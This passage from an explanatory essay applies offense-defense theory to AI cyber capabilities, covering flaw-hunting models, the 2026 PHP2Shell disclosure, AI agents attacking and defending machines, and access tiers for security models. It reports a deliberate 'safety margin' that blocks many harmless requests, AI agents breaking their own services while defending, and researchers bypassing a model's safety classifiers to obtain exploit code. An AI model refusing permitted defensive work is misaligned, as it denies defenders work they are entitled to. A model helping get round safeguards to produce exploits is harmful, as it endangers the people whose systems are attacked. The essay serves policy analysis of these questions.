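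Jervis concludes that almost no weapons are useful only for attacking, but that some are almost exclusively defensive. This helps a funder more than a treaty negotiator, because a funder can expect to find a few projects that protect people without threatening anyone. Defenders could also use nearly every weapon a negotiator might want to ban, so negotiators will have to argue about how offensive each one is, as the delegates did in 1932.

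Even weapons that are recognizably offensive or defensive may also be weaker evidence of a state's intentions than Jervis hoped. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) describes the view of "offensive realists", who think states can rarely trust each other's intentions. They see little hope that a state can prove it is peaceful through the forces it chooses, because an aggressor has reason to send the same signal.

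### A ratio of costs

The other half of the theory, whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, at least looks measurable. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces.

Suppose a country has spent $10 billion on the army that guards its border, and its neighbor would need a $30 billion army to break through. The ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's is 3, and a higher ratio favors the defender. If a mountain range ran along the border, the neighbor might need $60 billion, which would raise the ratio to 6 with the same kinds of weapons. If the neighbor wanted only a strip of farmland near the border, $15 billion might be enough, and the ratio would fall to 1.5.

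The ratio describes a whole situation, including the terrain, the attacker's goal and everything both armies own, so a single weapon such as a tank has no ratio of its own. To assess one weapon, we have to compare two situations that differ only in whether that weapon is available. Suppose both countries can now buy a cheap anti-tank missile, and the neighbor would need $40 billion to defeat a defender who still spends $10 billion. The missile has raised the ratio from 3 to 4, so it favors defense on that border. Both countries must have the missile in this comparison because an attacker can also use it, for example to hold captured ground against a counterattack.

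Critics of offense-defense theory had objected that nobody can divide weapons into offensive and defensive. Sean Lynn-Jones replied in *Offense-Defense Theory and Its Critics* (1995) that the theory does not need such a division, only a judgment about whether a technology makes attacking easier or harder overall. This is a good reply for a theory about war, but it does not provide the list of weapons to ban that the delegates at the Geneva conference wanted.

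A recent study of Taiwan shows that such a judgment depends on much more than the weapon itself. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda assess drones using four indicators from Glaser and Kaufmann: cost, territorial goals, how well the two sides choose their strategies, and how they use their forces. They conclude that drones can help Taiwan by increasing an invader's losses and complicating its supply lines, but only if Taiwan buys drones cheaply, can keep producing them and adapts its military doctrine. The study assesses drones only for one island facing one opponent, and an island is about the most favorable terrain a defender can have.

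### Four lines of criticism

In *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), the political scientist Jack Levy found that writers had defined the balance by how easy it is to conquer territory, by the characteristics of weapons, by the resources an attacker needs and by the incentive to strike first. A claim that is plausible under one definition can be false or empty under another, and he concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful.

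Nuclear weapons illustrate his problem, because they can reasonably be described as favoring either attack or defense. If the test is whether a country can protect its people, attack seems to have an overwhelming advantage, since nobody can reliably stop a large nuclear attack from destroying cities. Jervis looks instead at whether a country could gain by attacking. He treats nuclear deterrence as equivalent to an advantage for defense, because an attacker would be destroyed in return and so has nothing to gain.

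Glaser and Kaufmann answer Levy by defining the balance as a single ratio and keeping to that definition. But it covers only the conquest of territory, so it can't be applied to stolen data or a released virus. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) instead speak of "an" offense-defense balance, which exists only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. We can then ask about the balance between ransomware gangs and hospitals, but we shouldn't expect the answer to hold for spies and defense ministries.

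Lieber's *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000) tests offense-defense theory against four major changes in military technology since 1850: railroads, the revolution in artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons. Theorists usually count railroads and tanks as offensive because they made armies more mobile, and the new guns as defensive because their firepower stopped advancing troops. Lieber disputes this sorting. He accepts that technology occasionally favors offense or defense, but concludes that governments' beliefs about the balance have little effect on whether they go to war.

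Railroads support his doubts about the sorting. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about a possible railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum predicted that the line would give Britain a "considerable defensive advantage" if Britain built it, and Russia a "considerable offensive advantage" if Russia did. There may have been sound geographical reasons for the difference, but the technology and the place were the same in both cases.

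Tanks are nearly as hard to classify. They led the German breakthrough in France in 1940, but France and Britain together had more tanks than Germany. Jervis cites the strategist Bernard Brodie's view that a concentrated French armored reserve could have cut off the breakthrough and turned it into a German disaster. Jervis replies that France would not have needed tanks if Germany had had none, whereas Germany needed them to break through whatever France had. His reply is somewhat persuasive because it explains why a ban on tanks might have helped France, even though its existing tanks were useful for defense.

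The interwar period is better evidence for Lieber's claim about beliefs. Britain and France expected defense to dominate the next war as it had the last, and Jervis thinks this made them more relaxed about German arms. Hitler wanted conquest anyway, so Germany looked for tactics that could overcome the defense. A belief that attacking is hard may therefore calm peaceful governments without stopping an aggressive one.

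However, Lieber's conclusion matters less for sorting AI capabilities than for offense-defense theory. A funder wants to know whether a tool will lead to more successful break-ins, and that question can have an answer even if the balance doesn't affect how often states fight.

Stephen Biddle, a military analyst, raised a problem that does carry over to AI. In *Rebuilding the Foundations of Offense-Defense Theory* (2001), he argued that how armies use their forces matters more than the technology they have. His book *Military Power* (2004) compares battles that turned out differently from what one would expect given the weapons used. In March 1918 the German army advanced about 40 miles through British lines with hardly any tanks, in a war that had seemed to prove the power of defense. In July 1944 a British attack near Caen, with hundreds of tanks and command of the air, gained only a few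 miles against a deep and well-organized German defense.

Glaser and Kaufmann deal with differences in skill by assuming that both sides use their forces as well as they can. This isolates the effect of the technology, which we need to do to rate it, but their offense-defense ratio may then predict real fights badly. For software, we would have to assume that every hospital installs its security updates promptly.

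The last criticism concerns the theory's main prediction. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. But Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, suggests that the opposite could happen. If attack has the advantage on land, war may be more of a gamble, and leaders who dislike risk may avoid starting one. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extends a later model of Fearon's and finds that states do worst when attack has a middling advantage. If that is right, making attack a little harder when it is very easy could leave states worse off.

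Yoav Gortzak, Yoram Haftel and Kevin Sweeney tested the simple version of the theory statistically in *Offense-Defense Theory* (2005) and found little support for the idea that the balance affects how often states fight. The result should lower our confidence, but it cannot settle the question, because any such test needs a number for the balance, and scholars disagree about even the best-studied periods. Jervis quotes a scholar who thought that attack gained the advantage in the nineteenth century, then notes that the American Civil War does not fit.

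### The advantage can change direction

Garfinkel and Dafoe find a different weakness in the cost ratio. In Lynn-Jones's example, a state must invest $3 million to defeat one that invests $1 million, a balance of 3:1. This implies that it would need $6 million to defeat one that invests $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio often changes as both sides invest more, and that the change can favor attackers at first and defenders later.

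They show this with a simple model of an invasion. In the model, an invader can strike at any of ten points along a border. Because the defender does not know which, it spreads its troops evenly. Each side can usefully fight with at most 10,000 soldiers at one point, and the invader loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes.

| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Invaders who get through |
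|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 12,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |

The armies are equal in every row, and the weapons never change. With small armies, the invader can mass its troops against a thinly held point. As the armies grow, the defender fills the whole border, and massing stops working because no more invaders fit at one point. Liddell Hart, who had wanted to ban heavy guns in 1932, made a similar argument in 1960 about how many troops a defender needs to hold a given length of front. A much more detailed 1991 model by Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen variables, shows the same pattern.

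Hunting for software flaws works similarly. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker can use a flaw only if they find it and the defender misses it. The chance of that is *p*(1 − *p*) for each flaw, so the attacker can expect to have 100*p*(1 − *p*) usable flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (*p*) | Flaws the attacker finds, on average | Of these, flaws the defender has missed | Chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw |
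|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 99.9 | 0.1 | About 10% |

Better tools for both sides help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula gives the same result. *N* is the number of flaws, *A* is the attacker's effort and *D* is the defender's, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. Until one side has found every flaw, the attacker expects *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws. With 100 flaws and both efforts equal to 100*p*, that is 100*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half.

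The formula also shows that no single ratio of the defender's effort to the attacker's describes flaw-hunting, because the ratio changes with the number of flaws the defender has found. A defender who has found 50 of the 100 flaws has used 50 units of effort. Half of the flaws the attacker finds will still be usable, so the attacker needs only 2 units to expect one usable flaw, and the defender has used 25 times as much. If the defender has found either 10 or 90 flaws, it has used 9 times as much effort as the attacker needs.

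The last column of the table is less encouraging for defenders than the averages. If one usable flaw is enough to do serious damage, a fall from 25 to 9 hardly matters, and the defender is not reasonably safe until it finds more than 99 percent of the flaws. But a defender may catch an intruder at a later step, so the actual risk is probably somewhere between the two columns.

The model also assumes that the program gains no new flaws. In practice, programmers keep adding them, and a defender who finds flaws more slowly than programmers create them will never catch up. The model also treats every flaw the defender finds as fixed. But flaws can be found much faster than they are fixed, as the earlier example of Claude Mythos Preview showed, and attackers can still use a known flaw until it is fixed.

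The assumption that the two sides search independently probably overstates the attacker's strength. If both used the same tool and found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would have nothing usable at any value of *p*. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that more overlap favors the defender, and suggest that highly optimized automated tools may produce more overlap than human researchers do. Older evidence pointed to little overlap. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that an attacker was unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender had found, so defensive searching achieved very little. In the model, this corresponds to *p* = 0.1, where the defender's work makes only one of the attacker's ten finds unusable.

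The pattern holds only for technologies where the defender can cover every point an attacker could use, and where fully covering a point is enough to stop an attack there. Missile defense probably does not meet both conditions. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping the missile it is aimed at, then on average two out of ten missiles get past ten interceptors, and 20 out of 100 get past 100. The defender cannot fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. As both sides build more, the attacker therefore keeps gaining.

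Drone swarms fall somewhere in between. Defending drones can hover, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn, so they might eventually fill the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible but far from certain that this would favor defense. They leave others to analyze pathogen attacks and phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into giving away access.

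### What survives for judging one capability

Offense-defense theory does not supply a permanent label for a capability, but the comparison behind its cost ratio is still useful if the analyst specifies what the attacker is trying to do, who has the capability and how much both sides already invest. The comparison does not depend on the disputed link between the offense-defense balance and war.

The example of the 100 flaws shows how much these details matter. Suppose both sides start at *p* = 0.1, so the attacker has 9 usable flaws, and a new AI system can raise *p* to 0.9. If only the defender gets the system, the attacker has 1 usable flaw. If both get it, the attacker still has 9. If only the attacker gets it, the attacker has 81. A funder could use even a rough estimate of this kind to decide whether to pay for a flaw-finding tool and whom to give it to. The funder would also have to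 allow for the intermediate stage, when a tool that will eventually help defenders gives attackers more usable flaws.

This is less useful to a treaty negotiator. Rival governments would make their own estimates of how many flaws remain and who would find them first, and they would have good reasons to keep those estimates secret. Even an agreed estimate would settle only whether attack or defense has the advantage. In Jervis's table, heavy investment in flaw-finding models might move the world from the left column to the right, but not down to the row where observers can tell attack from defense.

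## Can AI cyber capabilities be separated into attack and defense?

Repairing a software flaw or breaking in through it takes several steps, and AI can now help with all of them. Attackers and defenders start with the same steps but later do different work, so their capabilities are easier to separate at the later steps.

### From discovery to repair or attack

PHP is the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers noticed some worrying bugs in PHP in 2024 but saw no way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In August 2026 the security firm Calif audited PHP's code with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and built working exploits that would let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. PHP's maintainers then began working on a fix.

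A defender first looks for a place in the code where the program could misbehave, and so does an intruder. The defender then has to prove that the flaw is real, because many suspicious places turn out to be harmless. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team doesn't judge a report until a member has tried to reproduce the problem. A good report therefore shows how to trigger the flaw on a test machine, which an intruder also needs to know.

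Showing that a bug can be exploited can help defenders, so it can be a mistake to treat a working exploit as the first offensive step. Bugs in PHP, for example, stayed in place for two years until someone showed that they could be exploited. The Wassenaar states had the same trouble when their definition of intrusion software covered researchers' proofs of concept.

After that, the two sides' work does differ.

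| Step | Someone repairing the flaw | Someone attacking through it |
|---|---|---|
| **Discovery** | Searches the code for a place where the program can misbehave | Does the same |
| **Proof** | Triggers the flaw on a test machine | Does the same |
| **Assessment** | Works out what an intruder could do, to decide how urgent the repair is | Works out the same thing, to decide whether the flaw is worth using |
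| **Preparation** | Writes a repair and tests that the program still works | Makes the exploit work reliably on other people's machines |
| **Delivery** | Warns users without tipping off attackers, and gets them to install the repair | Finds targets that have not installed the repair |
| **Aftermath** | Checks for intruders who got in earlier | Extends the break-in, avoids detection, and steals or damages data |

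The shared steps alone do not protect defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak*, which describes the company's cybersecurity program, says vulnerability reports help only if someone then validates the flaw, writes and tests a repair, and gets people to install it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that in the program that paid for the PHP audit, security engineers check findings before maintainers see them and then help with the repairs.

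AI can also do the steps that mostly serve attackers. An intruder who gets in through a website's software may still have to get past the owner's restrictions on that software to take over the whole server. Calif's *The WordPress Chain Massacre* describes how the firm did this with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in under an hour. The firm estimates that a skilled person would usually need a few weeks.

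Hired testers have legitimate reasons to extend a break-in or hide it, but there are far fewer of them than programmers who need to find flaws and prove they are real. Restricting AI that carries out these late steps of an attack would therefore hinder defenders much less than restricting AI that finds flaws.

### How a repair reveals the flaw

When programmers publish a repair for a flaw, anyone can compare the new code with the old and see what changed. If the new code checks the length of a message, the old code probably did not, and an attacker can guess that overlong messages cause trouble. The attacker then has to understand only a few changes instead of searching the whole program. AI has made this work much quicker, as the earlier example of Mythos Preview showed.

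Publishing a software patch is about as defensive as an act can be, but it also helps attackers. The patch protects a computer only after its owner installs it, and until then the computer is in more danger than before because more people know about the flaw.

Maintainers try to shorten this dangerous period through coordinated disclosure. They keep the flaw secret while they work, give the fix to the largest operators first, and publish on an agreed day. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, reports that the companies involved kept the PHP flaws quiet because AI models can now quickly produce exploits for new flaws. This secrecy fails if someone leaks the flaw or an outsider finds it.

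### Agents on both sides

The DARPA competition described earlier measured how well AI systems find and repair flaws, but it had no attackers to compare them with. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) set AI agents against each other in 23 matches on Hack The Box, an online platform for practicing computer security.

In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical vulnerable computers. Each team had one agent defending its own computer and another trying to break into the opponent's. All four agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its computer, while the attacking agent started with only the target's network address. The platform kept checking whether each computer's services still worked, and a team lost points if its services failed.

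| What the team achieved | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack:** broke into the opponent's computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| **Defense:** found a flaw in its own computer | 28 | 60.9% |
| **Defense:** repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| **Defense:** repaired at least one flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| **Defense:** did both and had no intruder | 7 | 15.2% |

There were 25 successful repairs and 13 break-ins, a gap that would arise only about 2 percent of the time if the agents were equally good at both. But 14 of the 25 teams that repaired something did not keep all their services running, and defending agents frequently changed settings unrelated to the flaw. Only 11 repairs left everything working, which was not significantly different from the 13 break-ins in statistical tests.

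That is weaker evidence than it sounds that the two sides are equal. There were so few matches that the results are consistent with anything from a 22-percentage-point lead for attackers to a 14-point lead for defenders. The scoring was also uneven. A defender got credit for repairing one flaw even if others stayed open, and the researchers had no full list of the flaws on each machine. Attackers had little time for break-ins that take several stages. People sometimes had to steer the agents, and some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents.

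The percentages are also out of date, because Claude Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model and newer ones such as Mythos Preview are far better at writing exploits. The answer probably still depends on what counts as a successful defense. A hospital cannot accept a repair that shuts down its patient records, whereas a criminal can often tolerate an exploit that crashes some of its targets.

### Does the capability belong to the model?

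An agent is a model plus the software around it, and a test score does not show how much each contributed. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two contributions. They planted nine flaws, each of a different kind, in a program of about 550 lines, and added harmless code that a simple scanner might mistake for a flaw. Their model had only 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the whole setup ran on an ordinary laptop in about four minutes.

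They built a pipeline that combined the model with conventional parts: rules that flagged suspicious patterns in the code, test inputs prepared by hand to make the program fail, and a standard tool that detected memory errors while the program ran. The pipeline found all nine flaws.

The researchers then switched off the pattern rules, the prepared inputs and a step that corrected the model's labels. On its own, the model triggered none of the nine flaws. It pointed to the right line of code for two of them and correctly named the kind of flaw for one. Even in the full pipeline, the only flaw the model was credited with finding was also found by another part.

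The perfect score means little, because the researchers had adjusted the pipeline against the same nine flaws over five versions. The gap between nine and zero is more informative. A regulator who saw only the score might have judged the model dangerous and restricted it, although losing the model would hardly have hindered an attacker who had the rest of the pipeline.

Riegler and colleagues did not test larger models, so their result does not show how much help a strong model needs. The earlier examples suggest it needs much less, since Mythos Preview worked with a very simple setup and Otto managed with free models. As models get stronger, the source of the capability seems to shift from mostly the pipeline to mostly the model.

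The user's knowledge can matter too. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif used only generally available models and no special tools in its work on PHP, and that Calif said knowing the language's history mattered more than the model. Calif sells expertise, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible for bugs that earlier researchers had seen and dismissed.

This makes it hard to separate attack from defense by restricting models. A rule that covers only the strongest models will miss what people can do with weaker models and a good pipeline. If the rule were extended to pipelines, it would have to cover pattern scanners and error detectors, which programmers routinely use to make software safer.

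### Arguments about who gains

Real defenders protect far more than one computer, for far longer than 15 minutes. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, then asked how AI might change each one.

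Defenders have the advantage of designing their own networks, and they can monitor them and prepare to recover from an attack. Intruders also need time and have to get past every layer of protection. But attackers choose the target, the moment and the goal, and need to succeed only once. They are also helped by defenders' need to keep systems reliable and by defenders' greater bureaucracy.

The arguments that attackers need only one success and that they have to get past every defense can both be true of the same attack, though they seem to contradict each other. A bank may have thousands of computers, any one of which could let an intruder in, but the intruder may then have to get through several more barriers to reach the payment system. AI that finds flaws helps the intruder get in, and AI that watches the network helps the bank notice what the intruder does next.

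Lohn finds no single answer to whether AI favors attack or defense. According to CSET's executive summary, defenders could gain more if AI reliably did the tasks that now overwhelm them and if they kept up with the faster discovery of flaws. They could then benefit from their ability to slow intruders down. CSET considers this far from guaranteed, partly because AI also makes digital systems larger and more complex, and AI components can have vulnerabilities of their own.

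Withers (2025) is more worried about attackers. *Tipping the Scales*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, argues that AI had mostly helped defenders until then but that this could change. One reason is that the most capable models are expensive to run. Suppose a thorough search for vulnerabilities costs $1,000 per program and a company runs 5,000 programs. The company would have to spend $5 million to search them all, but an attacker could spend $20,000 searching 20 promising ones.

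This is a serious objection to the prediction from Garfinkel and Dafoe's model that heavy investment eventually favors defenders, because a defender may never be able to afford that much. The objection is strongest for software that a company wrote for its own use. When many organizations use the same software, one search for vulnerabilities can help all of them, as the PHP audit that OpenAI paid for did.

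Withers also argues that attackers can tolerate unreliable AI better than defenders can, because attackers care less about failures and collateral damage. In the matches between agents, many defenders disrupted their own services, which supports his argument.

Withers also worries that AI could carry out a whole attack without people. Sophisticated attacks have taken months of planning and thousands of hours of labor, which he thinks helps explain why they played a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. An AI that did this work at machine speed could let armies launch cyberattacks when they needed them. The danger here comes mainly from the later steps of an attack, which repairing software does not require. Withers does not think the outcome is fixed, because which side gains the advantage varies between tools and depends on decisions about research and release.

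### Organizations that repair slowly

These arguments mostly assume that defenders use the tools they have. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, doubt that this holds for "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have few security staff and install updates late. They cite British government figures showing that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19 percent had trained any staff in cybersecurity in the past year.

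Many of these organizations have been safe because they were not worth attacking. A criminal who expects to make $2,000 from a small firm will leave it alone if the attack needs $5,000 worth of skilled labor. If AI cuts that cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable, even though the firm's defenses are no worse. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to give attackers working exploits sooner, so even firms that reach today's best standards may be too slow.

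AI tools that repair software flaws can protect companies that install updates but help attackers break into companies that don't. Suppose AI lets the maintainers of a program repair 50 flaws in a year instead of 10. A company that installs every update promptly removes all 50. A company that installs none has the same flaws as before, but attackers can now use the published repairs to find 50 of them instead of 10.

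### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The discovery of the PHP flaws helped defenders because Calif reported them. Weeks later, Google's Wiz team found the same flaws independently with several AI tools, including the model Calif had used. This overlap suggests that AI may be making rediscovery more likely than Rescorla thought in 2005, at least for software that many people examine. More overlap helps defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but it also means they can count on less time before an attacker finds the same flaw.

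Someone may already have done so. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patch came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Whittaker thinks highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

The repair was slow. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, dates the formal report to August 27, the first proposed repair to September 25 and the final version to October 18. The repair changed 390 files because so much of PHP's code relied on the assumption that had to change. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, also blamed slow collective decisions and a shortage of specialists for months of delay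 on one flaw. CSET had identified this problem, in which AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them.

Large web hosts had been preparing for the repair's public release on October 22, but news of the flaws leaked first. On October 20, screenshots of an anonymous post about the flaws spread, and a security company publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Calif itself published a video of its exploit by mistake. PHP's maintainers released the repair a day early.

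Chainguard, a software supplier, had published repaired versions before the agreed time. Its chief executive justified this by citing reports of attacks, but ericlbarnes (2026) found that unconvincing in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. Whether or not the early release was justified, it protected Chainguard's customers and gave attackers a repair to study before most other users had one.

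The European Union's and Britain's cybersecurity agencies advised organizations to take systems offline, and many websites went offline. InfoQ reports that operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP at all. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that many servers had outdated versions and describes mass activity by attackers soon after the patch came out.

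That activity did not at first become the mass hacking that many people had expected. Whittaker wrote on October 30 that keeping the details secret while the biggest web hosts got the fix had probably prevented many break-ins, but that much of the internet was still open to attack.

Later reports were less reassuring. The November 4 headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described an exploit chain that "ravages servers". *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws two weeks later, including one that an October fix had not fully repaired.

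By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The low early damage is poor evidence of an overreaction, because taking websites offline also kept attackers away from them. The low damage also doesn't prove that AI favors defense. Whittaker points out that these flaws were hard to exploit, which probably held back most attackers, and a flaw that was easier to exploit could have led to far more damage after the same leak.

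A ban on AI that finds flaws or writes exploits would not have made PHP safe. The bugs had been there for more than a decade, and maintainers who knew of them had not fixed them because they seemed harmless. Without Calif's exploit, the bugs might have stayed there until an attacker wrote one.

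## Can access be sorted by user and purpose instead?

An AI company can choose who uses a model even if it cannot separate the model's defensive abilities from its offensive ones. **Differential access** means giving a capability to chosen users, such as defenders, before or instead of others. The company then has to decide whether Mozilla, for example, can be trusted with the software flaws it finds, rather than whether finding flaws is offensive.

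Advocates of differential access want companies to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals, but also to consider whether important defenders could make good use of them. They argue that companies usually consider only how attackers could misuse a capability. If a company withholds a strong model and a hostile government then steals it or builds its own, defenders will face attacks they have had no chance to prepare for.

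### Matching capabilities to defenders

Advocates have paired five offensive capabilities with defensive counterparts, to help companies decide which defenders need which capability. The last column compares each pair.

| Offensive capability | Defensive counterpart | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| **Researching targets** | Watching for threats and keeping track of one's own systems | Large: both gather information about networks and their weak points |
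| **Writing attack tools and malware** | Writing and automating security tools | Large: the descriptions differ mainly in the purpose |
| **Using tools for the routine steps of an attack** | Running security tools and controls | Large: many of the tools are the same |
| **Staying hidden during and after an attack** | Detecting and investigating intruders | Small: the tasks are opposites, though each side studies the other's methods |
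| **Getting in through flaws or by manipulating people** | Writing safer software and removing flaws | Partial: both find flaws, but only attackers need to manipulate people |

A company could use this list to match capabilities to users, but not to remove the capabilities in the left column and keep those in the right. A model good at spotting intruders would help a national emergency response team more than it would help someone who hunts for flaws on their own.

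How much access a user gets would then depend on how capable the model is, how important the user is to everyone's security, and how safely the user can handle it. Companies would promote weak models widely and keep the strongest from nearly everyone. For models in between, they would sort users into tiers. Makers of operating systems and major security products might get a model with almost no restrictions. Smaller security firms and vetted researchers could have their version write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, but not plan an attack on a particular target. Everyone else would get a version that refuses to do either.

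Advocates have sketched four schemes. One gives early access to firms that make security products for energy companies, because many energy companies lack the staff to use a model themselves. Another lets independent researchers request exploits if they prove their identity and accept closer monitoring. A third brings together a small group of major software makers to look for flaws before they release their products. In the fourth, the owner of a very dangerous model shares it with almost nobody but uses it to test other organizations' defenses. This protects the model better, but the organizations have to let its owner into their systems. If the owner is an intelligence agency, they may also worry that it will keep the flaws it finds for its own use.

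### One model in two forms

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners Mythos Preview in April 2026, resembled the scheme for major software makers. The law firm Cravath (2026) reports that Anthropic announced the model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software. But the contracts at first kept partners from sharing some of what they learned with defenders outside the group, which could leave everyone else who runs the software exposed to flaws that only the partners knew about. Rep. Gottheimer had asked Anthropic to cancel those terms, according to his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*.

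On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with restrictions on cybersecurity requests and some biology requests. The main safeguard is a set of safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. When they block a request, it goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

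The two versions therefore differ as finished systems but not in their underlying capabilities. This lets the public use the model for other work, but it means the public version is only as safe as its safeguards.

OpenAI also sorted access by user. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. The government had asked for this limit, according to the German broadcaster DW. By August, Calif was auditing PHP with a generally available version, so the partners had a head start of two months at most.

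### Anthropic's four categories

When Fable 5 returned to the public in July, after the dispute described below, Anthropic published a list of what the model's classifiers should block. The table gives two examples from each category.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 does | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited use** | Building ransomware; evading antivirus software | Blocks it | Relative benefit: attackers gain far more than defenders |
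| **High-risk dual use** | Writing exploits; testing a network by breaking into it | Blocks it until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users | The user's authorization |
| **Low-risk dual use** | Finding flaws that other models can find; scanning publicly accessible systems | Allows much of it but blocks a large fraction | Relative benefit and, for flaws, what other models can already do |
| **Benign use** | Repairing known flaws; analyzing records of network activity | Allows it, apart from mistakes | Relative benefit: defenders gain, with little chance of abuse |

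The first line, between prohibited and high-risk use, depends on more than relative benefit. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practice evading antivirus software, but prohibits the technique because it can do great harm and is common in real attacks.

Authorization separates legitimate from harmful cases within the high-risk category. But a hired tester and a thief may send the same request, and Fable 5 cannot reliably tell them apart, so it refuses members of the public even when they have authorization. Anthropic instead sorts users when it decides who gets Mythos 5.

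Anthropic classes the search for a software flaw as low-risk if other widely available models could find the flaw, and high-risk if they could not. It gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have given attackers something new, but the same ability adds nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw.

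This is a sensible test for one company, because refusing to find flaws that attackers can find with another model mostly hurts defenders. But its result depends on what other models can already do. If one company releases a much better flaw-finder, by mistake or to win customers, every other company can then treat the same ability as low-risk, even if nobody has decided that it is safe. The test is also hard to apply to a single request, because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it.

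### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic also has the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It calls these blocked requests the "safety margin", and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose users send 10,000 requests about security, of which 100 are harmful. A lenient classifier might stop 90 of the harmful requests and 200 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A stricter one might stop 99 harmful requests and 1,500 harmless ones. It would stop 9 more harmful requests but would also block 1,300 more harmless ones, or about 144 for each additional harmful request stopped. This could be worthwhile if a single harmful answer might help shut down a power grid, but not if the attacker could get the same answer from another model.

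This affects defenders most, because their requests look the most like attackers' requests. A programmer checking code for flaws is much more likely to be blocked than someone who wants help with a letter. Passing the request to Opus 4.8 helps because the programmer still gets an answer, but that model is less able to find difficult flaws. The independent researchers whom advocates of differential access wanted to help are at a particular disadvantage if they can only use the public version.

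### The dispute of June 2026

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take both versions offline. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic, took the concern to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

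Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic the next day that it would need a license to give either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone.

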